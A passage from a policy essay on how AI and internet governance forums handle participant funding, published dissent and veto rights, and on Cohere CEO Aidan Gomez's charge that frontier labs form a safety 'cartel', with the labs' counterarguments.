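GNI asks NGOs, investors and academics for only "nominal" dues, but low dues don't cover the cost of staff time. Its charter also allows the board to remove any participant that attends nothing for more than 12 months. A charity that loses its only technology specialist is more likely to break this rule than a large company like Google.

Paying groups for their time would barely slow the firms down or make them reveal more, but it would take a large share of a small forum's budget. If GNI had paid ten charities $50,000 each in 2016, it would have spent more than half of its annual budget. The source of the money also matters, as it does for the AI Safety Fund's research grants. A charity would be freer to criticize the companies if a foundation provided the money and someone outside the forum awarded it for several years at a time.

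#### Published dissent

A member that can publish its disagreement alongside the forum's document doesn't have to resign to protect its reputation. GNI's rules make this difficult when the disagreement arises from a confidential discussion, because members may not even reveal that the discussion took place. The board publishes summaries of its meetings without attributing remarks to anyone. When EFF left GNI, it wanted to work with companies directly and publish what it knew "under our own name, with our own provisos". Partnership on AI rarely revealed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so readers also couldn't tell which members disagreed with them.

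Firms reasonably worry that an engineer won't describe an embarrassing failure if a charity can publish it the next week. But a forum could keep its discussions confidential and limit published dissents to objections to the final text. The privacy groups could have explained their position on consent in a page without quoting anyone. Allowing dissent would also make the forum's agreed documents more persuasive, because readers would know that critical members could have objected publicly and didn't.

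#### Blocking votes

Vetoes are the most powerful of the four and the slowest. Suppose a forum takes three months to write a draft, and each group of members has a 70 percent chance of accepting it. If one group decides, the forum needs 1.4 drafts on average, or a little over four months. If four groups each have a veto and decide independently, a draft has a 24 percent chance of passing, and the forum needs 4.2 drafts on average, or just over a year. Real drafts improve as people object to them, so the delay may be shorter, but if two groups want incompatible things, the forum may never agree on a draft.

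A veto also can't make a company do anything. If the privacy groups had been able to block the guidelines in 2016, the trade associations could have left and published the same three pages themselves, though not as the result of a government-hosted multi-stakeholder process. A blocking vote is therefore most useful for controlling what a forum publishes in its name, and GNI's list of decisions that need support from every group is close to this. Giving anyone a veto over urgent security warnings would be dangerous.

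### The cartel charge

Small developers also complain about influence. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay, Aidan Gomez of Cohere published a reply, *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. He accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", as quoted by The Straits Times.

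Two days later, he told an investment summit in Toronto that the risks were real, but that solutions should come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry, and be coordinated globally by countries (Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He also praised President Trump for opposing self-regulation, though Trump, who had called warnings about AI destroying humanity a hoax, had very different reasons.

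Gomez has a commercial interest in this argument, though his objection could still be right. Cohere sells models that customers can run on their own systems, so it benefits as governments and companies outside the United States grow more distrustful of American laboratories. In June, Gomez had warned that relying on foreign AI providers is a security risk (Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*).

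Critics with different politics have made similar points. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would crush new companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the state-run China Daily described the plan as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". China also has an interest in the matter, since Amodei's essay discussed slowing its progress.

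The laboratories can defend starting small on practical grounds. If the most capable models pose the worst dangers, the few companies that build them are the ones that have to change what they do, and there is no reason to burden a small firm whose models can't do anything comparable. Testing these models also takes scarce experts and a lot of computing power, which is why Hassabis expected industry to pay most of the cost. Three companies can also agree on a method sooner than 30. Amodei doesn't want to rely on volunteers for long, since he also wants regulation that covers every American frontier company.

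This is a good argument about whom the rules should cover first, but Gomez was mostly asking who should write them. A developer that is too small to need testing today may cross the threshold in two years, and by then its larger rivals will have chosen the tests, the auditors and the fees. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion but 10 percent for one that brings in $200 million, and the smaller company would start paying just as it becomes a serious competitor. Companies that build no frontier models also have a stake, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

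A forum can decide separately whose models to test and who votes on how the tests work. The planned Standards Authority, whose first round of assessments may leave out Meta and many open-source developers, could test only the most capable models and still give smaller developers and civil society groups a vote. Hassabis's original proposal did some of this by including board seats for independent experts and open-source representatives. The founders could also charge for testing in proportion to revenue and give every developer the same right of appeal. These measures would slow the founders down somewhat, and they might be less frank with a smaller firm such as Cohere present. But Cohere could help decide what a test should measure and how much it should cost without seeing anyone's unfixed weaknesses.
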